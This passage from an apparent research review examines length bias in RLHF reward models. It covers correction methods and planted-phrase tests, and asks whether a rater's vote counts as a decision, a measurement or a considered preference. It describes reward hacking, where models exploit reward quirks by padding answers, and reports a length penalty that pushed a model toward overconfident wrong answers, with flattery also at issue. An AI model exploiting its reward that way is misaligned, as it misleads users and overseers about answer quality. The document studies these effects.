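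*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also does not name the spurious features. Its method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. Training makes that part predict the labels and removes from the other part anything that would help predict them. The paper assumes that spurious features do not cause human preferences. Where length sways raters, it helps predict their labels, so this training would tend to put length into the part that determines the score.

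The four sets of assumptions lead to different treatment of the same raters:

| Method | How it decides what to ignore | If raters favour length itself (world B) | If length carries useful detail (world C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Beyond Reward Hacking* | The developer names length | Removes the preference | Also removes credit for the detail that goes with length |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | A language model lists what matters | Removes it, unless the list lets length in | Keeps credit for detail if the list includes it |
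| Rewriting at a fixed length (Kim and colleagues) | The developer names length and holds content fixed | Removes the preference | Keeps credit for detail that survives the rewriting |
| CausalRM (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*) | Whatever fails to predict the labels | Tends to keep the preference | Tends to keep credit for detail |

### Planted phrases and natural length

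These methods succeed most convincingly on features that the researchers planted themselves. To test CausalRM, its developers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones. If they chose these answers independently, the answer with the phrase won in 94% of the pairs where only one had it (0.64 / 0.68). In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both winning and losing answers. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with one trained on unaltered data, while CausalRM lost 1.7.

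The phrase was added after people had voted, so it cannot have influenced them, and the test is a case of world A by construction. The result is a little puzzling, because a phrase that predicts the labels so well should end up in the part of the representation that CausalRM uses for scoring. The method also compresses that part, which may keep the phrase out, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

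*Beyond Reward Hacking* used the same 80% and 20% split with the phrase "Yes, you are right." After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. One version of the length-bin method, adapted to this phrase, reduced this share to 19.8%. A version that applied the penalty to winning and losing answers together reduced it only to 62.6%.

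Nobody knows in advance how much of the preference for natural length a model ought to lose. CausalRM's test of length used only mathematics. Its average score for winning answers hardly varied with their length, whereas the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. A steady score seems right when only the final result matters, but it doesn't show how a model should treat a longer explanation of a tenancy agreement. On general instructions, *Beyond Reward Hacking* found that a stronger penalty made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. This confirms that the penalty works as intended, but doesn't show that the original preference was a mistake.

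Kim and colleagues tested their models on Chatbot Arena votes in which a clearly shorter answer had won. Their starting reward model agreed with these votes 24.9% of the time, and their retrained version 49.3%. Random guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%. Retraining also raised the average score on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs for reward models, from 48.6% to 50.6%, which is still close to chance. These two results are little evidence that the model had learned to judge content instead of length.

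The language model trained with the new scores gives better evidence of a useful change, at least by the standards of AlpacaEval's AI judge. Its answers became little more than half as long, yet its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, even without any correction for length.

### What the corrected models lose

A reward model that stops using length will usually do worse on pairs in which raters chose the longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports results for these pairs separately from those in which raters chose the shorter answer. Its method first trains a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone, then retrains the reward model so that its scores no longer correlate with those predictions.

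| Share of votes predicted correctly | Ordinary reward model | After the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model based on Qwen, longer answer won | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| Model based on Qwen, shorter answer won | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| Model based on Gemma, longer answer won | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Model based on Gemma, shorter answer won | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely moved, falling by 0.4 points for one model and rising by 0.9 for the other. The paper argues that the accuracy lost on pairs where the longer answer was preferred did not reflect real skill, since a rule that always picked the longer answer would get all of those pairs right. This is a fair account of world A. In world B, the model has lost real information about how its raters vote, and in world C it may have lost real information about which answers helped them.

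The paper acknowledges in its statement of limitations that the true correlation between human preference and length may not be zero, and calls for more research. Yet its training pushes the correlation towards zero. In the fitted curve, scores rose with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, which suggests a more complicated relationship. The French voting data had a similar shape, and in both cases it is unclear whether the initial increases in length were useful to readers.

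One response is to let the correction depend on the request. According to *Bias Fitting*, the method of Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* analyses each prompt and adjusts the weighting of the reward to suit it. This makes sense if someone who asks for a full explanation wants more words than someone who asks for a date. However, it does not remove the risk that the correction lowers true quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists the work of Bu and colleagues among five studies in which true quality fell in at least one of the settings tested.

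Developers can also train a reward model to prefer a feature as often as people do, instead of trying to remove the preference entirely. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on new pairs in which the originally preferred answer was preferred to a version of the rejected answer with more jargon, more vagueness or more of another feature. The models' disagreement with human votes fell by 17.0 percentage points for jargon and 22.7 for vagueness. The retrained models also chose the longer version much less often, but their disagreement with people on length fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. So a model can choose long answers as often as people do and still choose different ones.

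Disagreement rose by 4.7 points for structure, where people and models had agreed from the start. The interval includes zero, so the rise may be due to chance, but one would expect a rise after training a model against a style that people like.

### Pressure moves to other features

Removing one preference from a reward model leaves the others in place, and the language model will still learn whatever raises its score. Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 to a careful answer of 200 tokens and 2.5 to a brisk, confident and wrong one of 120 tokens. A length correction that subtracts one point per 100 tokens lowers the careful answer to 1.0 and the wrong one to 1.3, so the confident, wrong answer now scores higher.

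*Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this effect and reports a real case. The researchers trained a small language model with a reward model's score minus a penalty for length, and compared runs with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong one. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strong one, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The chance that it stated more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one also fell, from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so the correction would have looked successful if the researchers had checked only that test and the length.

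Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the changes in both. How it did so is less certain. The paper's explanation is that training for a high score began to increase confidence instead of length. But a model penalized for length may also drop its qualifications, or the reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. Either way, greater confidence is a bad side effect of shortening answers, because Hosking and colleagues found that people missed a larger share of the errors in assertive answers.

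A penalty on length would also tend to favour flattery. In 14,375 replies to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

A correction can even fail on the feature it targets. The same researchers re-examined a published method that estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, measured over pooled answers to different prompts. But reward models are used to compare answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of those four, the new preference was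 stronger than the one it replaced.

Tests on a fixed set of answers will miss such problems, because training changes which answers the language model writes. If training runs to its optimum, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the language model before training and β controls how closely the new model stays to it. An answer's probability depends on what the original model was inclined to write as well as on the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no measure computed on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the reward models and the test data are identical and only the original language model differs.

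The researchers recommend training a language model with the corrected scores, then measuring its quality and the features that the correction did not target. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show success by this standard.

### What a benchmark gain proves about the raters

Many of these methods raise benchmark scores. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. Such gains don't necessarily show that the style the model stopped using was spurious.

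In a hypothetical benchmark, checked facts determine the right answer, which is the longer one in half of the pairs. A reward model that favours longer answers gets 90% of pairs right when the right answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter, or 65% overall. After a correction, it gets 70% of both kinds right. The five-point gain shows that relying on length had hurt the model on this benchmark. The calculation doesn't use the reason for the original votes, so the gain would be the same whether the training votes came from world A, where length merely accompanied accuracy, or world B, where raters really favoured length. The same gain could also occur in world C if the benchmark's wrong answers are as detailed as its right ones.

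The benchmark itself may have stylistic quirks. Wang and colleagues note that on RewardBench's mathematics questions, the right answers present their results in a box and the wrong ones put them under a heading. A reward model could gain or lose points there just by scoring one format higher than the other. GPT-4 also helped decide which answers were correct in one of the harder categories, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

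A flat benchmark score is also weak evidence about raters. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models, average RewardBench scores barely changed. The models had moved closer to people on jargon and vagueness, and hardly at all on length, but this was visible only in the votes on rewritten answers.

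## What raters say they want compared with what they reward

A rater who votes for an answer because it is longer may endorse the influence of length, meaning they approve of it after learning about it, or may wish length hadn't counted. Developers could defend a reward model that ignores length by arguing that raters would not want length to count. This argument matters most to those who give considered preferences more authority than quick choices. The obvious way to check it is to ask raters what they want and compare their replies with their votes.

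### A survey followed by ratings

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a public dataset of what people said they wanted from language models and how the same people rated models' answers. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that a model's answers had qualities such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held about six conversations each. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100.

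Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these opening answers, rated by 1,396 participants. They compared each answer only with others to the same message, so differences between people or between questions could not produce the results. They also adjusted for which of the 21 models wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. Seven of their text measurements were meant to match the seven survey qualities they studied. Another five, including length, covered features the survey left out.

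| Feature of the answer | Rating points per standard deviation | Quality in the survey it was meant to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Similarity to the participant's message | +3.69 | Helpful and relevant |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Freedom from defects such as broken-off sentences | +1.58 | Well written and coherent |
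| Words of caution | +0.05 | Safe |

Length had the strongest association, at 5.56 points, but this is modest given that the best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the association with length fell to 1.84.

The PRISM researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not distort the ratings, and the median answer in the analysis had 57. In answers this short, another sentence can easily add something useful, so these associations cannot show whether participants rewarded the extra length or the extra content.

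### Reading hidden qualities from visible cues

Most participants said that nearly everything mattered. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 out of 100 and factuality 88.7, while agreement with the participant's own values averaged 54.2. Chen and colleagues therefore worked mainly with relative priorities, measuring each importance rating against the same person's average. They let the reward for a feature depend on the matching priority:

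reward for the feature = β + γS

S is how far the person placed that quality above their own average, in standard deviations. β is the reward from someone who gives the quality average priority, and γ is the extra reward for each standard deviation of added priority. If people reward what they say they want, γ should be positive. It averaged 0.09 across the seven qualities, too small to distinguish from zero. For example, people who gave factuality high priority did not give detectably more credit to answers dense with numbers and names, the feature meant to represent factuality.

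These people may not have known what they wanted, or numbers and names may be a poor measure of what they meant by "factual". A theory from the psychology of judgment helps explain the second possibility. According to the lens model, people often cannot observe a quality directly, so they infer it from visible cues. For example, a shopper judges whether a banana is ripe by its colour. A sticker on the banana is just as visible but has nothing to do with ripeness. In the model, how well a cue predicts the quality is separate from how heavily a person relies on it.

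A reader usually can't tell whether an answer is factual without checking it, and may judge by its length or layout instead. In the PRISM data, participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference.

A rater can sincerely want accuracy and still reward length. If the best models start to write tersely, the rater will still want accuracy, but choosing longer answers will be a bad way to get it. Whether raters endorse the influence of length may therefore depend on how well length predicts accuracy.

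To test whether the choice of measure mattered, Chen and colleagues tried two others. One combined all twelve text features, weighted by how well they predicted participants' perceptions of a quality. The other was the reputation of the model that wrote the answer, meaning how highly other participants had rated that model for the quality. With all three measures in one regression, the average γ was 0.00 for the original text features, 0.33 for the combination and 0.85 for reputation. People who gave factuality a high priority did favour models that others found factual.

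### Four explanations for the mismatch

These results support the explanation that the original text features were poor measures of what people meant. They don't prove it, because reputation also has the advantage of averaging many people's impressions, which removes much of the noise in any one impression.

Averaging could also mislead if reputation reflected only general quality. Models with a good reputation for one quality tended to have a good reputation for the others (average correlation 0.92). Chen and colleagues therefore removed the part of each reputation common to all seven qualities, and the average γ was still positive, at 0.29. When they paired each priority with a model's reputation for a different quality, the average γ was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of regression. So people's priorities carried some information about specific qualities.

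Raters' stated preferences also differ from their ratings partly because the effect of length depends on context, which a single statement such as "I prefer short answers" cannot capture. One standard deviation of extra length added 1.68 more points to an answer's score in conversations about controversial subjects than in conversations on any topic. It also added more when the participant had written a longer opening message.

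Limited self-knowledge is the hardest explanation to test, because testing it requires a reliable estimate of what each person rewards. When the researchers split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the feature weights separately for each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. So a mismatch between what a person says they want and what they appear to reward could just be noise in the estimate.

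People seem to differ in how much they reward length, though six conversations are too few to show which people differ. A statistical model of the whole group estimated the average reward for length at 0.23, in units of each person's typical spread of ratings, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If these rewards follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants favour shorter answers when other measured features are equal. A sizeable minority may therefore not share the average preference for longer answers, let alone endorse it.

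### When people mention length themselves

The survey had no question about length, so its replies could not directly contradict a preference for longer answers. But participants also wrote comments after each conversation, and some mentioned length unprompted. Chen and colleagues searched the comments for set phrases and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers and 24% asked for longer or more detailed ones.

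Each participant then received a score, which was the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. Participants with higher scores rewarded length less. Someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations, and never for longer ones, gave about 1.2 fewer points per standard deviation of length than someone who made neither request. Since the average reward for length was 5.56 points, that person would probably still rate longer answers higher.

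The association also held when the score used only earlier conversations, so it did not only reflect raters' reactions to the answers they were rating. But requests for longer answers were much more common than requests for shorter ones, so the result may come more from people who wanted more detail than from people who wanted brevity. The search for these requests was also crude. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about a quarter of the search's matches were not requests, and that the search had missed roughly four out of five actual requests.

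Participants' relative priorities did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length. Their unadjusted importance ratings did (p = 0.006), mainly because people who cared more about an AI reflecting their values rewarded length less, which the researchers had not expected. Abstract wishes may therefore help predict how much someone rewards length, though a direct request is easier to interpret.

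Participants also rated their reasons for preferring an answer, such as that it was well written. These ratings closely tracked how they judged the answer on the same quality, but barely tracked its measured features. This fits the lens model, in which people would report the quality they inferred but not the cue they inferred it from. Developers therefore can't rely on raters to say whether length influenced their votes.

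### Lasting wishes and predictable choices

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited the PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 took part. When they saw the description of a desirable AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. They also still rewarded length, as each additional 100 characters in a model's first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen.

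Two of the four models in this experiment had received further training on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and the other with an adjustment for each individual. Participants chose the individually adjusted model in 31.8% of trials and the pooled one in 28.5%, against 25% expected by chance. Both models' first answers averaged 49 characters longer than those of the model they were built from. At the rate above, that difference corresponds to odds of about 1.25, slightly below the pooled model's actual advantage of 1.31. Much of the pooled model's gain may therefore have come with longer answers. The participants' wishes were stable, but nobody asked them whether they approved of this effect.

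In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers described their tastes, and then each chose the passage they preferred in 100 pairs of short literary passages. The best method that learned from a reader's own choices predicted 75.8% of that reader's other choices, while the best method using stated tastes predicted about 62%. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the researchers kept whichever stage of the more accurate method's training did best on the test pairs, and each test had only about ten pairs. A simpler method that learned from a reader's own choices without this advantage also reached about 62%.

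Chung and colleagues suggest that their survey may have missed relevant preferences, that 60 readers may be too few to learn from, or that stated preferences may conflict with actual choices. Only the last of these would be evidence that people choose against their own wishes.

### Which one is mistaken?

A rater may ask for brief answers and then give a long one the highest rating. The rating may be a mistake if the answer seemed thorough only because it was long. The request may be a mistake if the rater was thinking of padding when they made it and then welcomed the extra detail. There may also be no mistake, because the question needed more explanation than most. All three cases produce the same mismatch between what the rater asked for and what they chose, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

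Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the qualities and the concrete features of answers separately, and ask people beforehand what they want on those same dimensions. This would address the mismatch between measures and give better evidence about causation. To learn whether raters would give up their stated preferences or their choices when the two conflict, researchers would also have to show them the conflict and let them revise.

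Economists have already compared the rules people say they want with the choices they make between lotteries. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) offered people general rules, for example that anyone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. If participants adopted a rule, it could be used to make a choice for them that determined their payment. They wanted the rules about 85% of the time. The researchers then presented lotteries designed to lead people to break the rules, and showed them the conflicts. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do some of both or change nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of violations, dropped the rule in 13% and changed nothing in just over a third.

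A similar test for length could begin with a rule such as "when two answers give me the same information, choose the shorter one". Raters who adopted the rule would agree to have it used to choose some of the answers they received in a later task. They would then judge pairs in which the longer answer contained either padding or useful detail. Afterwards, the researchers would show them the pairs where their votes broke the rule, side by side with the padding highlighted, and report how often padded versions had won across the whole group. They would need the group figure because one person's habit is hard to establish. A rater who picked the padded version 62% of the time would have to judge about 70 pairs before that rate differed clearly from an even split.

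Raters who kept the rule and took back their votes for padding would be treating padding's influence as an error, while those who dropped the rule and kept their votes would be endorsing that influence. Some would probably do neither, as in the lottery experiment, and what they want would remain unclear.

Highlighting the padding might suggest to raters that they ought to reject it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the lottery experiments as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck checked for this pressure by also offering the opposite of each rule, which people accepted only about 10% of the time. In a test of length, the opposite rule would favour the longer answer. Another group could review their votes without any highlighting, to show how often people change their minds anyway. Researchers could tell a further group, in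 equally neutral words, that accuracy had influenced their votes. If that group took back their votes just as readily, the revisions would be weak evidence that raters object to length in particular.

The test should also rely more on revised votes than on explanations. In an experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose between AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, with no chance to compare the two. They didn't report the swap in 91% of these cases, and some based their reasons entirely on the rejected answer. Raters who defend a vote for a padded answer may also be making up a reason on the spot. It would help to keep both answers visible and to ask again a week later.

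The pairs with useful detail would matter as much as the padded ones, because raters might take back their votes for padding but stand by their votes for longer answers that were more informative. Subtracting points for every extra word would then remove an influence they had endorsed along with one they had rejected.

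## What a preference label is evidence of: competing answers

Asking raters to review their votes produces more choices that someone still has to interpret. When a rater picks a padded answer, a developer can't tell from votes alone whether the rater likes long answers or mistook length for quality.

### Taste or mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the general problem of working out what people want from what they do. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a planner p, the decision procedure that turns those wants into behaviour, biases included. Write π for the behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits it if

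p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

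Their planners contain no chance element, but the same problem arises for a rater who picks the longer answer 62% of the time. Suppose two answers differ only in length. Let v be what the extra length is really worth to the rater, and m the amount by which length distorts the rater's view of an answer's worth. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(longer wins) = σ(v + m)

The 62% tells us that v + m is about 0.49, and nothing else.

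| Worth of length to the rater (v) | Error caused by length (m) | Description of the rater | Longer answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.49 | 0 | Values length and judges correctly | 62% |
| 0 | 0.49 | Doesn't care about length but mistakes it for quality | 62% |
| −0.49 | 0.98 | Dislikes length but greatly overrates long answers | 62% |

World B, in which raters favour length itself, therefore contains three kinds of rater. The padding experiment can't distinguish them, because padding wins 62% of the time with each. Ordinary reward model training treats votes as noisy but unbiased reports of what raters want, so in effect it assumes that m is zero, and no vote could contradict that assumption.

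Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Some absurd pairs are very simple by this measure. One describes a person who wants nothing but still behaves as observed. Another describes a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they do. Each requires little more than a description of the behaviour itself, and any pair that fits must contain at least that description.

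Simplicity isn't even enough to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. If we reverse the signs of both the wants and the biases in any sensible account of a person, we get someone who wants the opposite but reliably chooses what they like least, and so makes the same choices. This account is almost as simple as the original, because two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. For example, our rater could value length at −0.49 and vote for whichever answer seems worse, which again gives σ(0.49), or 62%.

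These results hold only for programming languages in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as reasoning well, and that these don't come from observation alone. People make such assumptions all the time. If a chess player leaves the queen undefended, we assume the player made a mistake rather than wanted to lose.

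The assumptions need not be perfect to be useful. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but in its experiments the inferred rewards consistently improved as the assumed model came closer to how people behave. A rough account of how length misleads raters may therefore be better than none, provided there is evidence for it besides the votes.

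Experiments can reveal some biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how well each one seems to work. Suppose the options are chatbots. A wordy one helps the user half the time, but the user mistakes 24% of its failures for successes, and so sees a success rate of 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.62. An unbiased user would behave the same way if the chatbots' real success rates matched the ones this user perceives, so someone who saw only the choices could not tell which user was biased.

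An experimenter could then make the chosen chatbot fail many times in a row. Users who see what they expect will keep returning to it, while unbiased users will give up. The test doesn't work on users who recognise every failure but overlook a fixed share of successes, because they react to a run of failures just as unbiased users do. The experimenter also has to know what counts as a failure, which for chatbot answers requires a standard for a good answer before looking at the votes. There are at least four views about where that standard should come from.

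### The vote settles it

One view is that there is no standard behind the vote. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) is about how economists should judge people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent. It takes choices as a guide "because they are choices", not because they reflect some underlying goal. If that is right, nobody has to separate v from m, and since the rater chose the longer answer 62% of the time, the reward model should give it a lead of 0.49.

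There is also a political argument for this view. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developers' own judgments to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority. Raters with authority act as a "mini-legislature", whose decisions developers have a reason to follow even when they disagree. This role is attractive where there is no fact to discover. For example, somebody has to decide how chatty a model should be, and a cross-section of the public arguably has a better claim to do so than the company's staff.

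According to Coyne, raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developers have agreed, at least implicitly, to let them decide. Visitors to a comparison website choose to take part, so they don't meet the first condition.

Some votes may also express no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of research in which people answered survey questions without holding an opinion, or made one up on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These judgments were about harm, not length, but a rater who picks the longer answer to finish sooner may also have no opinion about which answer is better.

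A defender can reply that elections count careless ballots too, and that whoever decides which voters are thoughtful enough to count has a great deal of power. On this view, flaws in the votes don't by themselves give anyone else the right to decide. That seems a fair reply on matters of taste, but it is a poor one on matters of fact, because no number of votes can make a wrong dose of medicine right. Coyne therefore recommends dividing the rating task into separate dimensions and giving raters the role that suits each.

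If a preference label is treated as a vote, length that only impresses raters should count in full. Evidence still matters, but it has to be about the voting. If raters who saw the same pairs again a week later reversed their votes about half the time, there would be little decision to respect. The wording of the question also matters. Raters may be making a decision when asked which answer they prefer, but when asked which is more accurate, they are giving evidence and can be wrong.

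### The vote as a measurement

Calling the effect of length a "bias" usually implies that a rater's vote measures an answer's quality. This view fits much of what developers do. They write guidelines for raters, recruit people with relevant degrees and check labels for errors, which would be odd if a vote couldn't be mistaken. It also fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters miss many factual errors, particularly in confident answers.

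Educational testing has terms for such mistakes. The construct is whatever a test is supposed to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a test can fail to measure it. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores vary because of something outside the construct. For example, a test of subject knowledge with needlessly difficult wording gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge deserves, and a reading test can give candidates who already know the passage higher scores than they deserve. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of what it should measure.

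Like the familiar passage, length that only impresses raises an answer's score without making the answer better. Messick describes irrelevant variance as reliable, meaning that it recurs and doesn't average out as random error would. Adding raters can therefore make the majority's choice less accurate. If raters are independent and each is more often right than wrong about a pair, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. But world B's raters pick the longer answer 62% of the time whatever its quality. A majority of 101 of them would pick it about 99% of the time, and would nearly always be wrong when the shorter answer was better.

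The measurement view requires someone to decide what the construct includes, which Messick calls "a tricky and contentious issue". His example is skill in explaining mathematical ideas, which may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of what American mathematics teachers' national standards call mathematical power. Similarly, layout could be irrelevant to an answer's accuracy but still be part of its helpfulness. A developer could define quality narrowly and then dismiss everything else that raters respond to as error. If the developer also checks raters against answers written in-house, the raters are, in Coyne's terms, extending the developer's own judgments, and "measurement error" means disagreeing with the developer.

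Messick argues that researchers must justify a construct and produce evidence that a given influence lies inside or outside it. They can ask participants to think aloud while working, compare novices with experts, or alter the task and see whether scores change as the theory predicts. They should also look at what happens when the scores are used. Choosing a construct still involves a value judgment, but if a developer states the construct before collecting votes, others can at least test it. A measure can also be too narrow, and one that ignored presentation altogether would probably underrepresent helpfulness.

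Under this view, length that only impresses raters is measurement error, and a reward model should ignore it. Evidence that the length does more than impress them could change this verdict. For example, if raters thinking aloud turned out to use a repeated conclusion to check that they had understood the argument, that would be a reason to count the repetition as part of helpfulness.

Whether a trait is relevant also depends on what the scores are for. Messick notes that reading skill is relevant to a test meant only to predict performance on a task that requires reading. Similarly, length is relevant to a reward model that only has to predict votes.

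### What would the rater choose on reflection?

A third view defers to the rater's considered judgment over a hurried one. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. These visitors do not want to be hit by a car, so their action is a poor guide to what they want, and we can say so without imposing our own values.

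Bernheim and Rangel offer a formal way to handle choices that vary with framing. They describe a choice situation by a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature that may affect the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to welfare. For example, d could specify which option is the default. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

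Suppose a rater picks whichever of two answers, A and B, is padded. If padding is an ancillary condition, these votes conflict and the method ranks neither answer above the other. If the same rater always picks a third answer, C, over both A and B, however they are padded, then C ranks above them. This test is demanding because the rater must never pick the lower-ranked answer over the higher-ranked one. A rater who picks the longer answer 62% of the time sometimes picks the shorter one, so a strict reading would leave most pairs of chatbot answers unranked.

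It isn't obvious that padding is an ancillary condition, either. To separate ancillary conditions from features of the option itself, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the car, whereas the moment at which the person chooses would change with the chooser. By this test, length belongs to the answer, since whoever receives the answer has to read all the words no matter who picked it. Bernheim and Rangel do allow analysts to draw the line elsewhere, but a developer who treats padding as mere framing then makes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

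Their account of mistakes is more useful here. They would set aside choices made by someone who misunderstood the options, and they call such a choice a mistake if it conflicts with what the person chooses when they do understand. A developer could apply this by asking raters, after they vote, whether the padded answer contained more facts. If many wrongly said yes, then picked the shorter version once they knew the facts were the same, that would be evidence that length had misled them, or in the earlier notation that m was above zero. If they still chose the padded version, their preference would look more like a taste.

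Bernheim and Rangel do not go as far as saying that a person's considered preferences should take priority. A rater who looks back and decides which of two conflicting votes should stand is making one more choice. Giving that choice priority is arbitrary without a justification, and a further choice can't provide one because it would need justifying too. This complicates the test proposed in the previous section, in which raters see their votes for padded answers and may take them back. Anyone who gives the revised votes more weight needs a reason, such as evidence that raters understood the answers better the second time.

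Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there is always a considered preference to find. They accuse many behavioural economists of picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and of trying to work out what the agent would choose if the shell didn't interfere. In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had been given a mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Such a gap is hard to justify, but it doesn't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low.

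They also imagine a SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as an ordinary man called Joe but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, and may still find neither better overall. He could then take whichever is at the front without making any error of reasoning. Similarly, a perfectly informed rater could know that two answers contain the same facts and still feel drawn to the fuller one.

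Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. Households sometimes pay more than they need to for identical energy because the tariffs are complicated, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Preferring a padded answer is a similar mistake when someone only wants to know a shop's opening hours, but it is harder to call a mistake when someone is reading for company or reassurance.

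Beck (2023) replies more broadly, in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, that the idea of correcting preferences doesn't need an inner agent if we base it on structural rationality. Roughly, that means asking whether a person's attitudes fit together, whatever reasoning produced them. Suppose a rater wants the shortest adequate answer and believes that two answers are equally adequate, yet votes for the longer one. The vote conflicts with the rater's wish and belief. But coherence alone doesn't tell us whether the vote or the wish for brevity should change, so the problem of the two mug prices remains.

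Infante and colleagues offer a more modest alternative, which they call regularisation. An analyst may adjust inconsistent choices to fit a simple model, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the person really wanted. A developer who subtracts points for length could likewise defend the correction as a simplification that makes the scores easier to use, but could not then say that it gives raters what they truly prefer.

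On the reflective view, length that only impresses should therefore count if the rater would stand by the vote after understanding both answers, but not if the rater would take it back. If the revised votes change with the wording of the question or the order of the answers, reflection has no stable result, and there may be no answer to whether the length should count.

### What happens to the user afterwards

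On the fourth view, a label is evidence about the user's interests, and approval matters only as far as it tracks them. The person who votes is often not the person who needs the answer, and even when they are the same, the vote usually comes before anyone knows how the answer worked out. Serving the user's interests also differs from the quality of the answer itself, since a legal memo can be accurate and complete but of little use to a client who has two minutes to read it.

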